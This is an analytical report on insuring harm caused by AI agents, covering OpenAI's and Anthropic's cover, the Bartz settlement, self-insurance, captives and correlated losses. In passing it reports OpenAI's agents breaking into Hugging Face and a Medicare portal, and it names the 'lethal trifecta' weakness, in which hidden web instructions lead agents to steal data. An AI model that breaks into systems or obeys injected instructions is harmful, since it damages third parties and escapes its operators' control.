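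Aon is a broker, so it presumably arranged this cover with other companies, although Semafor calls it the insurer. Neither article explains whether the limit applies to each claim or to a whole year, or whether OpenAI's ordinary liability and cyber policies add to it. The "emerging AI risks" covered could also include the copyright suits that authors and The New York Times had brought, which might cost OpenAI billions, and the suit by the family of a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. If all of these claims fell under one annual limit, earlier claims and legal defence costs could use it up before people harmed by an agent were paid.

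The Decoder reported that insurers had become wary of "nuclear verdicts", which are extraordinarily large awards of damages. That would explain why they refused comprehensive cover to companies that could easily have paid the premiums. A $300 million insurance tower is sizeable for an ordinary business, and larger than the general liability cover that Hawaiian Electric had at the time of the Lahaina fire.

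The figure is now more than a year old, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal after the Financial Times published it. Insurers may have offered less cover at the next renewal, or OpenAI may have bought more. A prospectus could show how much it holds now, but OpenAI has not published one. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). Under American rules, OpenAI must publish its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it can start presenting the shares to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. OpenAI could list its shares as early as 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

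### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic says its existing insurance may not fully cover liability arising from third-party misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their deployment in high-risk environments, according to National Law Review. Anthropic adds that losses from wars, terrorism and natural disasters might exceed its cover for interruptions to its own business.

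Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident mentions a possible lack of expertise as well as capacity. These are separate problems. Insurers with plenty of capital may still refuse to sell a policy if nobody on their staff can judge the risk, and an insurer that understood the risk perfectly might not have the money. (The next section examines whether the industry has the money.)

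Anthropic also calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and warns that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all". This warning does not mean that insurers have already turned the company down.

National Law Review and Semafor both compare this market with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers had little historical data and priced the risk badly. Insurers later raised premiums, narrowed the cover and built better models, and a dedicated market developed. The comparison is a good reason to expect larger limits for ordinary AI mistakes over time. It gives less reason to expect them for catastrophes, because cyber insurers still exclude some of the worst attacks, including the most serious state-backed ones. Semafor also says the potential damages are probably higher for AI.

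None of the insurance passages quoted in these accounts, or by CBS News, gives the size of Anthropic's tower, so we can't compare it with OpenAI's. Companies have a good reason to keep their limits private, since a plaintiff's lawyer who knows that a policy pays up to $100 million will probably ask for at least that much. In an American federal lawsuit, the defendant has to show the plaintiff any policy that might pay the judgment, but the public usually doesn't see it.

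According to Sellers, the filing does mention that one kind of insurance, directors' and officers' cover, has become more expensive. This is understandable, because the IPO valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so a 1 per cent fall would cost shareholders $15 billion, and some might sue. But, as in the manufacturer's case, this insurance would not ordinarily pay outsiders harmed by an agent.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

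Anthropic has faced one claim much larger than its insurers would pay. Authors sued it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* for copying their books, many of which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In 2025 it agreed to pay them $1.5 billion plus interest, which EconoFact calls the largest copyright settlement in history.

Anthropic's settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. The amount per book was modest, but the number of books brought the total to about $1.5 billion. American law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum was around $75 billion. An AI agent that repeated one mistake across thousands of networks could also create a large liability from many modest claims, although its victims would have to prove their actual losses.

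Anthropic paid $300 million of its $1.5 billion book settlement during 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic recorded the other $1.2 billion as current liabilities, which are debts a company expects to pay within about a year. A court approved the settlement in July.

The Decoder reported in 2025 that Anthropic was using its own resources to help fund the settlement. The insurers' exact share is not public. If Anthropic had as much cover as the highest figure for OpenAI, and its insurers paid all of it on this claim, they would have covered 20 per cent of the settlement. So Anthropic very probably paid most of the settlement itself.

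Anthropic could afford to pay the settlement, which was only about 1 per cent of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it had by the end of June 2026. The authors also benefited from suing a company that was raising money easily and wanted to resolve the case before it sold shares to the public. Victims of a disaster might be suing a company in much worse financial condition.

Anthropic faces more copyright claims. Some authors and publishers left the settlement to bring their own suits, and NDTV Profit lists other cases by music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers. Anthropic disputes the claims in the unresolved cases. Although these suits don't involve agents, any payouts would come from the same cash, and possibly some of the same insurance, as payouts for damage caused by agents.

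### Self-insurance and captives

A company that pays its own losses instead of buying insurance is self-insured. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance that would draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. A self-insured company may set money aside in a special fund, or it may simply have no policy. Under American accounting rules, it can't record a liability for a disaster that may never happen, only for a loss that is probable and whose amount it can estimate, as Anthropic did with the authors' settlement.

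A more formal method is a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Many large companies have one, often in Vermont or Bermuda. The parent pays it premiums, a regulator requires it to hold some capital, and it pays the parent's claims under a written policy. The parent can write that policy to cover what other insurers exclude, such as damage caused by an AI agent that enters a stranger's network. A captive can also buy reinsurance directly. The parent may be able to deduct the premiums it pays the captive from its taxable income if the tax authorities accept the arrangement as genuine insurance.

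A captive does not bring in anyone else's money unless it buys reinsurance. Suppose a developer pays its captive $40 million a year. After five years without a claim, the captive has $200 million plus investment earnings. But if a $1 billion loss happens in the second year instead, the captive has $80 million, and the developer has to find the other $920 million.

A rich developer has good reasons to self-insure. An insurer's premium has to cover its expenses and profit as well as expected claims, and an insurer that can't estimate a risk will charge extra for the uncertainty. If a $50 million policy costs $3 million a year and the developer expects $2 million a year in claims, the policy costs it $1 million a year more, on average, than paying those claims itself. That extra cost makes sense for a small firm that a $50 million loss would ruin. Anthropic doesn't need protection from a loss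 of that size, because $50 million was less than 0.04 per cent of its cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Cover for a $500 billion loss would be useful to it, but no insurer sells that much.

The developer also avoids arguments about policy wording, keeps control of its lawsuits, and does not have to show outsiders how its models work. But customers often insist that a supplier hold insurance, and an insurer can handle hundreds of small claims more cheaply than a research laboratory can. Most large companies therefore bear ordinary losses themselves and buy a tower of insurance for some of the larger ones.

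The oil company BP was also largely self-insured when its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The accident eventually cost it about $65 billion, which it paid by selling assets and using income from its other oil fields. A self-insured company can evidently survive an enormous liability, but BP had decades of profits behind it and property that other oil companies wanted to buy. An AI developer's main assets are its models, staff and expected growth, and a disaster caused by those models would damage all of them.

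### Cash compared with cover

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had raised about $91.6 billion before fees from its IPO and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. Adding these to the June total gives about $249 billion, ignoring whatever the company has earned, spent or borrowed since June. The table compares these sums with a loss of $10 billion, roughly the damage from the NotPetya worm.

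| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reported limit for an affirmative AI policy | $50 million | 0.5 per cent |
| OpenAI's reported cover, October 2025 | Up to $300 million | Up to 3 per cent |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | All of it |
| The same with the share sales of November 2026 | About $249 billion | All of it |

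The last two rows assume that Anthropic will still have the money when the victims win their case. Anthropic raised it to build and run AI models, and has already promised much of it to suppliers. The Wall Street Journal figures reproduced by thezvi include contracts for $111 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay for "regardless of actual usage". The three contracts total $252 billion, slightly more than all the cash in the table.

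The comparison makes Anthropic look weaker than it is. The payments are spread over several years, and the company expects to meet them largely from revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October, according to Khaleej Times. But a serious accident could stop that revenue if customers left or a regulator ordered the company to switch off the model, and the computing bills would still be due. Large claims often take years to reach a judgment, so a developer could spend much of its cash before it owed the victims anything.

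An insurer must hold reserves for the claims it expects to pay, plus extra capital, and regulators check that it does. An AI developer has no general duty to set aside cash for people its agents might harm. It can lawfully spend its cash on chips or acquisitions, or return it to shareholders, as long as the company isn't insolvent or trying to cheat its creditors.

A company can choose, or be forced, to reserve money for victims. Two months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, under pressure from the White House, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims from the spill. It paid in instalments and pledged some of its American assets as security until it had finished. This gave claimants a fund that BP could not spend on drilling, but only after the oil had reached the shore.

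## How much could private insurers pay after an AI catastrophe?

If an AI developer ran out of cash after a catastrophe, the victims would have to rely on insurers for compensation. Discussions of what insurers could pay often confuse four very different amounts. The first is the cover one developer can buy, which is a few hundred million dollars at most. The second is the roughly $16 billion a year that businesses around the world pay for cyber insurance. The third is the $1.3 trillion of capital held by American property and casualty insurers, which sell most kinds of insurance other than life and health. The fourth is the small part of that capital they would risk on a single cause, and nobody publishes that figure.

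### The most one company can buy

Testudo's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of liability cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times). He sells AI insurance, so he benefits from talk of a shortage, but other evidence supports him. Munich Re's highest limit for AI errors is $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had $300 million of cover, though another person told the Financial Times that the real figure was significantly lower (Dey, 2025, *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*).

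Older industries can buy more liability cover. No public register of liability towers exists, so people outside the trade can't be sure which is the largest, but some are known to exceed $1 billion. PG&E recorded $1.38 billion of insurance recoveries for the Camp fire. Large airlines commonly carry between $1 billion and $2 billion of liability cover per accident. The mutuals that insure most of the world's ocean-going ships pool their claims and buy reinsurance together, which gives a shipowner roughly $3 billion of cover for most kinds of accident. Insurers built up these limits over decades, with long records of claims and, for ships and aircraft, treaties that set many of the rules on who owes what.

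Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* estimates that large companies buy an average of about $120 million of cyber cover in the United States and $90 million in Europe. Over the past five years, about ten cyber losses a year would have exceeded $120 million. Swiss Re, which sells reinsurance and would gain if companies bought more cover, suggests that some may need to double their limits.

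### A year of premiums

In its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026*, Munich Re estimates that cyber insurance premiums worldwide totaled nearly $15 billion in 2025 and expects them to reach about $28 billion by 2030. Swiss Re projects $16.4 billion for 2026. Munich Re, the market leader, took in only $1.7 billion of the 2025 premiums, according to its publication *The market will double every five years*.

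Insurers spend most of each year's premiums on that year's claims, staff and brokers' commissions rather than saving them for a disaster. They could also owe far more than they collect, because the total limits on their policies are always many times total premiums. If a business pays $1 million for $50 million of cover, for example, then on the same terms $16.4 billion of premiums would buy $820 billion of cover. The real ratio varies widely between policies.

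Premiums are more useful for judging how long insurers would need to recover from a loss. Insurers would need more than three years of the world's cyber premiums to cover a $53 billion loss, the average in Lloyd's most severe cloud scenario, even if they had no other claims or costs in that time.

### The capital behind every policy

When premiums fall short, insurers pay claims from their capital, which American regulators call policyholders' surplus. This surplus is an insurer's assets minus everything it expects to owe. American property and casualty insurers had $1.30 trillion of surplus in mid-2026, up from $1.13 trillion a year earlier, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026).

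Reinsurers worldwide had a record $800 billion of capital, according to an Aon estimate reported in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). That includes $144.5 billion of alternative capital, which pension funds and other investors put directly into reinsurance deals instead of buying reinsurers' shares. Aon's estimate for the end of 2025 was $785 billion, while Gallagher Re, a rival broker, counted only $648 billion of capital dedicated to reinsurance, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026). Adding the $800 billion to the American $1.3 trillion would count reinsurers based in the United States twice.

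Catastrophe bonds, which are part of the alternative capital, pay investors a high return, but the investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The market was worth $67.6 billion in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* (2026). Almost none of it could pay for damage by AI agents, because each bond covers only the disasters it specifies, such as Florida hurricanes. Of nearly $18 billion of bonds issued in the first half of 2026, about $17.3 billion covered property catastrophes (Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026* (2026)). Artemis found that bonds issued in 2025 for all risks other than natural catastrophes, including cyber attacks and terrorism, came to just over $1.1 billion.

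*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes bonds for AI catastrophes, starting at $350–500 million and perhaps growing to $3–5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only half of a loss the size of the one caused by the NotPetya cyberattack.

Insurers and reinsurers currently have more capital than they can easily use, and reinsurers have been cutting prices to win business. But the surplus is mainly in property insurance, and victims of an AI agent would mostly bring liability claims, which fall under casualty insurance. For reinsurance of individual American risks, Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) describes capacity as "abundant for property and constrained for casualty". Property prices in that market were down 20 to 40 per cent, while casualty prices were flat or up by as much as 15 per cent. Conditions are easier for insurers that reinsure a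 whole book of casualty policies at once. Still, Verisk reports that bodily injury and commercial liability losses kept getting worse in the first half of 2026.

### Why insurers cannot spend it all on one event

Insurers also need the same capital to pay claims from everyone else they insure, so an insurer that spent all of it on an AI disaster would have none left for a hurricane later that year. Verisk estimates from its models that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide, and losses in a bad year would be much higher. Actual insured losses in 2025 were $108 billion, according to Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026).

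The capital also belongs to thousands of separate companies. A family car insurer's capital counts towards the $1.3 trillion, but the insurer owes nothing to an AI developer's victims unless it sold a policy that covers their claims. If an insurer that sold such a policy fails, state guaranty funds take over some of its claims. These funds are meant mainly for households and small businesses. They typically pay at most $300,000 or $500,000 per claim, and many refuse claims from large companies.

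Regulators act well before an insurer runs out of money. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should happen only once in 200 years. American rules set a minimum based on the risks an insurer takes, and regulators can seize control of the company if its capital falls too far below that minimum. A prudent insurer therefore treats much of its capital as unavailable for paying claims.

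For these reasons, insurers limit how much they could lose to any single cause. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of capital and decides that no one event may cost it more than 5 per cent of that, or $500 million. It sells AI liability policies with limits of $25 million each. If all its customers use the same model, one fault could trigger a full payout on every policy, so the insurer has to stop after 20 customers, even though it has another $9.5 billion of capital. If every reinsurer in the world set aside 5 per cent of its capital for AI, the total would be $40 billion. There is no sign that they have offered anything close to that.

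Insurers can also limit these losses by excluding them. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents, but not events that could cause "widespread" incidents.

### The largest losses insurers have paid

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is the most expensive single event insurers have faced. Estimates of the insured losses range from about $65 billion to just over $100 billion in today's money. The higher estimates include payments by the federal flood insurance programme as well as by private insurers. Prices for American catastrophe reinsurance rose by more than half within a year, and investors soon put new capital into reinsurers they set up in Bermuda to sell cover at those higher prices.

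A much smaller loss can ruin insurers if it falls on too few of them. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $16 billion in 1992 and bankrupted around ten of them, mostly small companies with too many policies in Florida. In 2017, a year with three very destructive hurricanes, insured losses worldwide reached roughly $140 billion, yet reinsurers' capital grew from $595 billion to $605 billion by Aon's count. The losses were spread over many companies, which had charged premiums for hurricanes for decades. Few insurers have charged anything for silent AI cover, so they would have collected little in premiums to cover an equally large AI loss.

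The biggest liability loss, from asbestos, built up much more slowly. For decades insurers sold general liability policies that didn't mention asbestos to companies that made or used it. The rating agency AM Best has estimated that American insurers will eventually pay about $100 billion for the resulting illnesses. Limits on single policies did not prevent such a large total because thousands of companies could claim, and many could claim on a separate policy for each year that workers had been exposed. Asbestos and pollution claims brought Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s. By then American insurers had begun to exclude asbestos from new policies.

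Insurers can also offer less cover without having suffered a record loss. Reinsurers' capital fell by 15 per cent during 2022, from $675 billion to $575 billion, mainly because their investments lost value. The following year they raised prices sharply and made insurers keep more of each loss. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that cyber insurance could go through a similar correction, with sharp premium increases and less cover, if insurers keep charging too little.

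The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses. This was only 0.5 per cent of reinsurers' capital in 2017, but it led insurers to rewrite their policies. An AI disaster could also lead insurers to rewrite their policies, even if its losses were far too small to threaten the industry with bankruptcy.

### A thousand claims at once

The best-known estimate of how much insurers could pay comes from Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at Aon, in two Financial Times reports from late 2025. In October he said insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. He added that they could not afford a mistake by one provider that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*).

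According to Tom's Hardware's account of the November report, he said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* gives the single loss as $400 million and the number of correlated claims as "1,000 or 10,000". Neither account includes a calculation, so the figures are best treated as a well-placed broker's judgement.

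The arithmetic supports him if all the claims are that large. A thousand claims of $400 million would total $400 billion, which is half of all reinsurance capital and about 31 per cent of American insurers' surplus. Ten thousand would total $4 trillion, more than that capital and surplus combined. But a thousand claims of $15 million, the size of the distributor's claim in the earlier example, would total $15 billion. That is less than a year of cyber premiums, and insurers could pay it.

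Kalinich was talking about the losses insurers could bear, not the coverage they would sell. Insurers could evidently survive a $400 million loss at one developer, since ordinary cyber and property claims are sometimes larger. But a developer may still be unable to find enough insurers willing to provide $400 million of coverage between them.

### Losses compared with capacity

The table divides some of the losses described earlier by each of the amounts above. For example, Merck's NotPetya loss of $870 million is 2.9 times OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover. Nobody knows how much capital insurers would risk on a single AI failure, so the table uses $100 billion, at the top of the range for Katrina, as a generous guess.

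| Loss | One developer's cover, $300 million | A year's cyber premiums, $16.4 billion | Generous maximum for one cause, $100 billion | Reinsurance capital, $800 billion | US surplus, $1.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multinational (Merck), $870 million | 2.9 times | 5% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Many customers of one supplier (CrowdStrike), $5.4 billion | 18 times | 33% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
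| Spreading worm (NotPetya), $10 billion | 33 times | 61% | 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Attack on a cloud provider, $53 billion | 177 times | 3.2 times | 53% | 7% | 4% |
| Assumed AI disaster, $100 billion | 333 times | 6.1 times | 100% | 13% | 8% |
| 10,000 deaths at $13 million each, $130 billion | 433 times | 7.9 times | 1.3 times | 16% | 10% |
| Blackout, $243 billion | 810 times | 15 times | 2.4 times | 30% | 19% |
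| Extreme blackout, $1 trillion | 3,333 times | 61 times | 10 times | 1.3 times | 77% |

In the first row, an agent that disabled a single large multinational could cause almost three times as much damage as OpenAI's reported insurance would cover. An insurance tower as large as the biggest ones sold to airlines or shipowners would cover that loss, but not a failure that hit many customers of one supplier.

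If one developer were the only company liable, its insurers would owe no more than $300 million, even for the extreme blackout. The insurance industry would be in danger only if insurers had to pay out on a great many policies at once. These could include the victims' cyber and property policies and the liability policies of thousands of deployers that used the same model.

Cyber limits give some idea of how large that total could be. Swiss Re estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of large companies have cyber insurance. If 325 of the Fortune 500 held the average American limit of $120 million and all used it up, insurers would owe $39 billion. That is more than twice a year's cyber premiums but only 3 per cent of American insurers' surplus. Smaller firms are more numerous, but at most a fifth of them have cyber cover, which limits how much they would add. The property and general liability policies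 with no wording on AI could add far more, but nobody has a reliable total for those.

The industry's limit is probably between the $53 billion cloud attack and the $243 billion blackout. Insurers have survived losses larger than $53 billion, but a cloud attack would fall much more heavily on cyber insurers than a hurricane does, and some could fail. If insurers owed the full $243 billion for a blackout, it would cost them more than twice as much as any past event. The industry's total capital would still exceed that sum, but the most exposed insurers might not be able to pay their share.

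Lloyd's expected insurers to pay about $21 billion of the $243 billion blackout loss, and about $71 billion in the extreme version, which costs more than $1 trillion. On those estimates the industry would survive either blackout, mainly because households and businesses would bear most of the loss. If an AI developer and thousands of deployers were legally liable for the damage, insurers could have to pay more of it. Liability cases take years, so insurers would probably not have to pay everything at once, and they could use later premiums and investment income to meet some of the claims. But victims would have to wait for their money, and some insurers might fail before paying them.

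## Why is damage by AI agents hard to price and pool?

Insurers have far more capital than they will risk on AI, partly because two of their basic tasks, pricing and pooling, are difficult for this risk. Pricing means estimating the average cost of claims so that premiums can cover it. Pooling means collecting premiums from many customers and using the money to pay the few who have a loss. It works well only if the customers don't all have their losses in the same year.

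In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Some overlap, and Leung and colleagues condense them to six. The table uses a similar list but leaves out Berliner's questions about whether the law and public policy allow the insurance.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Damage by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Losses happen by accident | Usually accidental for the policyholder, but a known weakness can make a loss almost certain |
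| Measurable probability | Enough similar cases to estimate how often losses happen | Few claims so far, and the models keep changing |
| Bounded maximum loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | A limit caps each policy, but one fault can trigger many policies |
| Independence | One customer's loss does not make another's more likely | Many customers rely on the same few models |
| Information | The insurer knows roughly what the customer knows | The insurer often does not know what the customer's agents can do |
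| Affordable premium | A price that covers the claims and that customers will pay | Realistic for small limits, doubtful for large ones |

The requirement that insured losses happen by chance is a problem mainly when an agent has a weakness that attackers know about, such as the lethal trifecta, which lets them steal data by hiding instructions in a web page. If someone is sure to try this sooner or later, the loss depends little on chance. Leung and colleagues think companies should fix this weakness before they seek insurance against it.

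Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied all nine criteria to generative AI for the Geneva Association, an international body of insurance companies. According to CSIS, they found that generative AI fails three criteria, has some trouble with five and easily meets one. CSIS always lists the maximum loss and the insurer's lack of information among the three failures, but gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Jia and colleagues call the exercise "inherently subjective", so the count is best read as informed opinion.

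AI with a single narrow job meets the criteria for insurability better. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) applies them to software that diagnoses patients, and finds that losses are independent, that there are enough cases to insure, and that customers would accept the coverage limits offered. The finding of independence seems too generous, because a flaw in software used by 500 hospitals could lead to the same wrong diagnosis in all of them.

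### What correlation does to a pool

Suppose an insurer sells the same policy to 10,000 firms, each of which has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects 100 claims costing $100 million in total, so it has to charge each firm $10,000 plus something for expenses and profit. Its main worry is a year in which claims cost far more than $100 million. Actuaries measure how widely the total varies around its average by the standard deviation, which for *n* equal policies is:

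nσ√((1−ρ)/n + ρ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, which in this example is $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99,500. The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two firms' losses. It is 0 if their losses are independent and 1 if they always have losses together.

If the losses are independent, the formula reduces to σ√n, which gives a standard deviation of about $10 million. Claims would then total between $70 million and $130 million in nearly every year, and an insurer with modest spare capital could safely promise to pay them. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about $315 million, more than three times the expected total.

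| Correlation (ρ) | A second firm's chance of a loss, given that one firm has had one | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $10 million |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | $33 million |
| 0.01 | 2% | $100 million |
| 0.1 | 11% | $315 million |

Selling more policies would not solve the problem. If claims were independent, insuring 100,000 firms would reduce the standard deviation from 10 per cent of expected claims to about 3 per cent, which is why insurers like large pools. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would stay at about 315 per cent however many firms joined, because increasing *n* shrinks only the first term under the square root.

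A correlation of 0.1 could come from a fault in a shared AI model that appears once in a hundred years. In each of the other 99 years, about 68 of the 10,000 firms would have a loss, and the insurer would pay $68 million. In the year of the fault, about 3,230 firms would have a loss, and the insurer would owe $3.23 billion. The average is still $100 million a year. An insurer that collected exactly that much in premiums would make about $32 million in a normal year and look well run. Even if it saved all of this for 30 years, it would have less than a third of what it needed when the fault appeared.

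### How different are the models?

The three largest suppliers account for more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, by the estimate cited earlier. Insuring customers that use different suppliers may spread an insurer's risk less than it seems to, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong answers. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

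Forecasting tests give a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. One likely reason is that all three developers train on much of the same internet text. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on a single model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

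An insurer could not use 0.68 in the formula, because the correlation between firms' losses is probably far lower. In these experiments every model answered the same questions, whereas 10,000 firms give their agents different tasks and permissions. A mistake also leads to a claim only if the agent is able to do damage and nobody stops it in time. But even a correlation of 0.01 is enough to multiply the standard deviation by ten.

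Trout and colleagues say the available evidence suggests that accumulation risk, the chance that one cause leads to claims on many policies, is low for now or that insurers can manage it with exclusions. Most AI systems still do narrow jobs, and few companies have bought AI cover. They expect this to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few suppliers and give agents more important work. Exclusions also protect only the insurer, because they leave customers without cover for the shared failure.

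### Rare losses that dominate the average

Some risks have a heavy tail, meaning a few enormous losses account for much of the total cost. Past claims are then a poor guide to the average loss.

CSIS illustrates the range of AI losses with four cases: Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a fake video of its executives, Google was sued for $110 million for defamation, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes all four to AI systems confidently producing false content. That is wrong for at least two of them, because the fake video worked as the criminals intended and Anthropic was paying for copied books. The Google figure is also the amount claimed, not a loss. An insurer would price these as separate risks, each with a narrower range of losses than the list suggests.

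Even a single, well-defined risk can have a heavy tail. Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 small losses a year of $50,000 each, and once in a hundred years cause a disaster that costs $10 billion. The small losses cost $50 million a year, and the disaster adds an average of $100 million. An insurer with ten years of records has about a 90 per cent chance of never having seen the disaster, in which case premiums based on those records would cover only a third of the average annual cost.

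An insurer that knows such a disaster is possible still has to guess how likely it is. If the chance is 1 in 50 each year, expected claims are $250 million. If it is 1 in 500, they are $70 million. Ten years without a disaster would not be surprising in either case. Insurers often respond by charging extra, which economists call an ambiguity loading.

Trout (2024) suggests in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers add a margin to their prices to avoid the winner's curse. Suppose the expected claims on a policy are $1 million, and five insurers estimate them at $400,000, $700,000, $1 million, $1.3 million and $1.6 million. Their average estimate is right, but if each charges its own estimate, the customer buys from the cheapest insurer, which then loses $600,000 on average. An insurer that knows it will mostly win customers whose risk it has underestimated has good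 reason to add a margin.

If outsiders can't test the most capable models, insurers may charge for their own uncertainty instead of the actual risk, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Gallagher Re sees this problem with Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to vetted partners.

Competition can also push prices too low. In his 2025 paper, Trout considers a law that would require many AI companies to buy modest amounts of broad liability cover. He expects that competing insurers would make some effort to estimate the risk, then mostly "wait and see", and so probably charge too little.

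Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying insurance for businesses in six countries, and more than two thirds said they would accept premiums at least 10 per cent higher for AI cover. Among the smallest firms, fewer than 40 per cent said so. Jia and colleagues found the overall willingness surprisingly high and advise caution about it, since respondents did not have to pay anything. The survey is also weak evidence that firms would pay for large limits. For a firm that spends $500,000 a year on insurance, a 10 per cent increase is $50,000, which might buy a few million dollars of AI cover but nowhere near a billion.

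### What customers know and insurers don't

Adverse selection happens when the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy insurance and the insurer can't tell who they are. Suppose 100 careful firms let their agents read suppliers' price lists, and each has expected losses of $10,000 a year. Another 100 careless firms give their agents passwords and let them make payments, and each has expected losses of $50,000 a year. If the insurer can't tell the two groups apart, it has to charge every firm $30,000. The careful firms find this too expensive and leave. The insurer then loses an average of $20,000 a year on each careless firm that remains, until it raises the price to $50,000.

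In the Geneva Association survey, demand for cover was higher among firms that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures with it. Jia and colleagues see this as a possible sign of adverse selection. The evidence is weak, because insurers can ask about past failures and charge accordingly. Adverse selection is a problem only to the extent that firms can hide what makes them risky. In a 2024 paper, Trout suggests making insurance compulsory for developers of the most advanced models, so that careful ones could not leave the pool.

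Moral hazard arises after the sale, when insured customers take less care because someone else will pay. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on staff who approve its agents' riskier actions, and this reduces its expected damages from $500,000 to $100,000. Without insurance, the staff save the company more than they cost. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the $400,000 saving goes to the insurer, and the company could save $200,000 a year by letting the agents run unsupervised.

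An insurer can make the customer pay part of every loss, or require human approval as a condition of cover. Jia and colleagues suggest compulsory model audits, outside certification and a duty to report changes. But these measures work only if the insurer can check them. According to CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and concluded that insurers are often unsure whether a customer uses AI at all in its ordinary business.

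Cyber insurers had similar trouble with simpler questions. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, a consultant who has worked for several insurers, recalls that applicants said they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but half the time had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check such answers independently only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. Proeve adds that some insurers would rather not check, because an insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it could face a claim itself.

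### Past claims and changing models

Motor insurers can use last year's crashes to price this year's policies because cars and drivers change slowly. An AI agent insured in January may run on a different model by June and another by November. The developer can often switch models on its own servers without the insured firm doing anything. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the Geneva Association report, says this makes it hard to know when to assess the risk. He adds that a general-purpose model can respond to so many kinds of request that an insurer can hardly anticipate every accident.

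Attackers' behaviour also changes. Gallagher Re found that the time between the disclosure of a software weakness and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to CSIS. Claims from 2018 came from firms that often had months to install a fix. According to a panel discussion reported by techUK (2026), a British technology trade body, cyber insurers can predict little from old incidents even after 15 to 20 years of collecting data, and the most advanced ones now scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead.

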